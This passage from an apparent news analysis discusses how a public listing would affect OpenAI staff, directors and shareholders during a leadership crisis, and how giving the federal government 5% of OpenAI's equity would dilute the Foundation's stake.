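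A listing would also change a crisis like that of November 2023. Staff would no longer need Thrive or another single buyer to sell their shares. However, staff and directors would see the share price fall as soon as the board dismissed a chief executive or halted a major model. Shareholders could sue if they thought OpenAI had hidden the risk of such a decision, so the company would have a reason to explain the Foundation's powers clearly. Bracy noted that the Securities and Exchange Commission had proposed requiring less disclosure from companies with higher valuations.

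The Foundation may also have to protect its own stake. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the federal government 5% of their equity, but it has not said where its own shares would come from. At a valuation of $852 billion, 5% of OpenAI is worth about $43 billion. If OpenAI Group issued new shares, every shareholder's stake would shrink by 5%, and the Foundation would lose about $9.5 billion. If the Foundation supplied all the shares, it would lose the $43 billion and the other investors would lose nothing.
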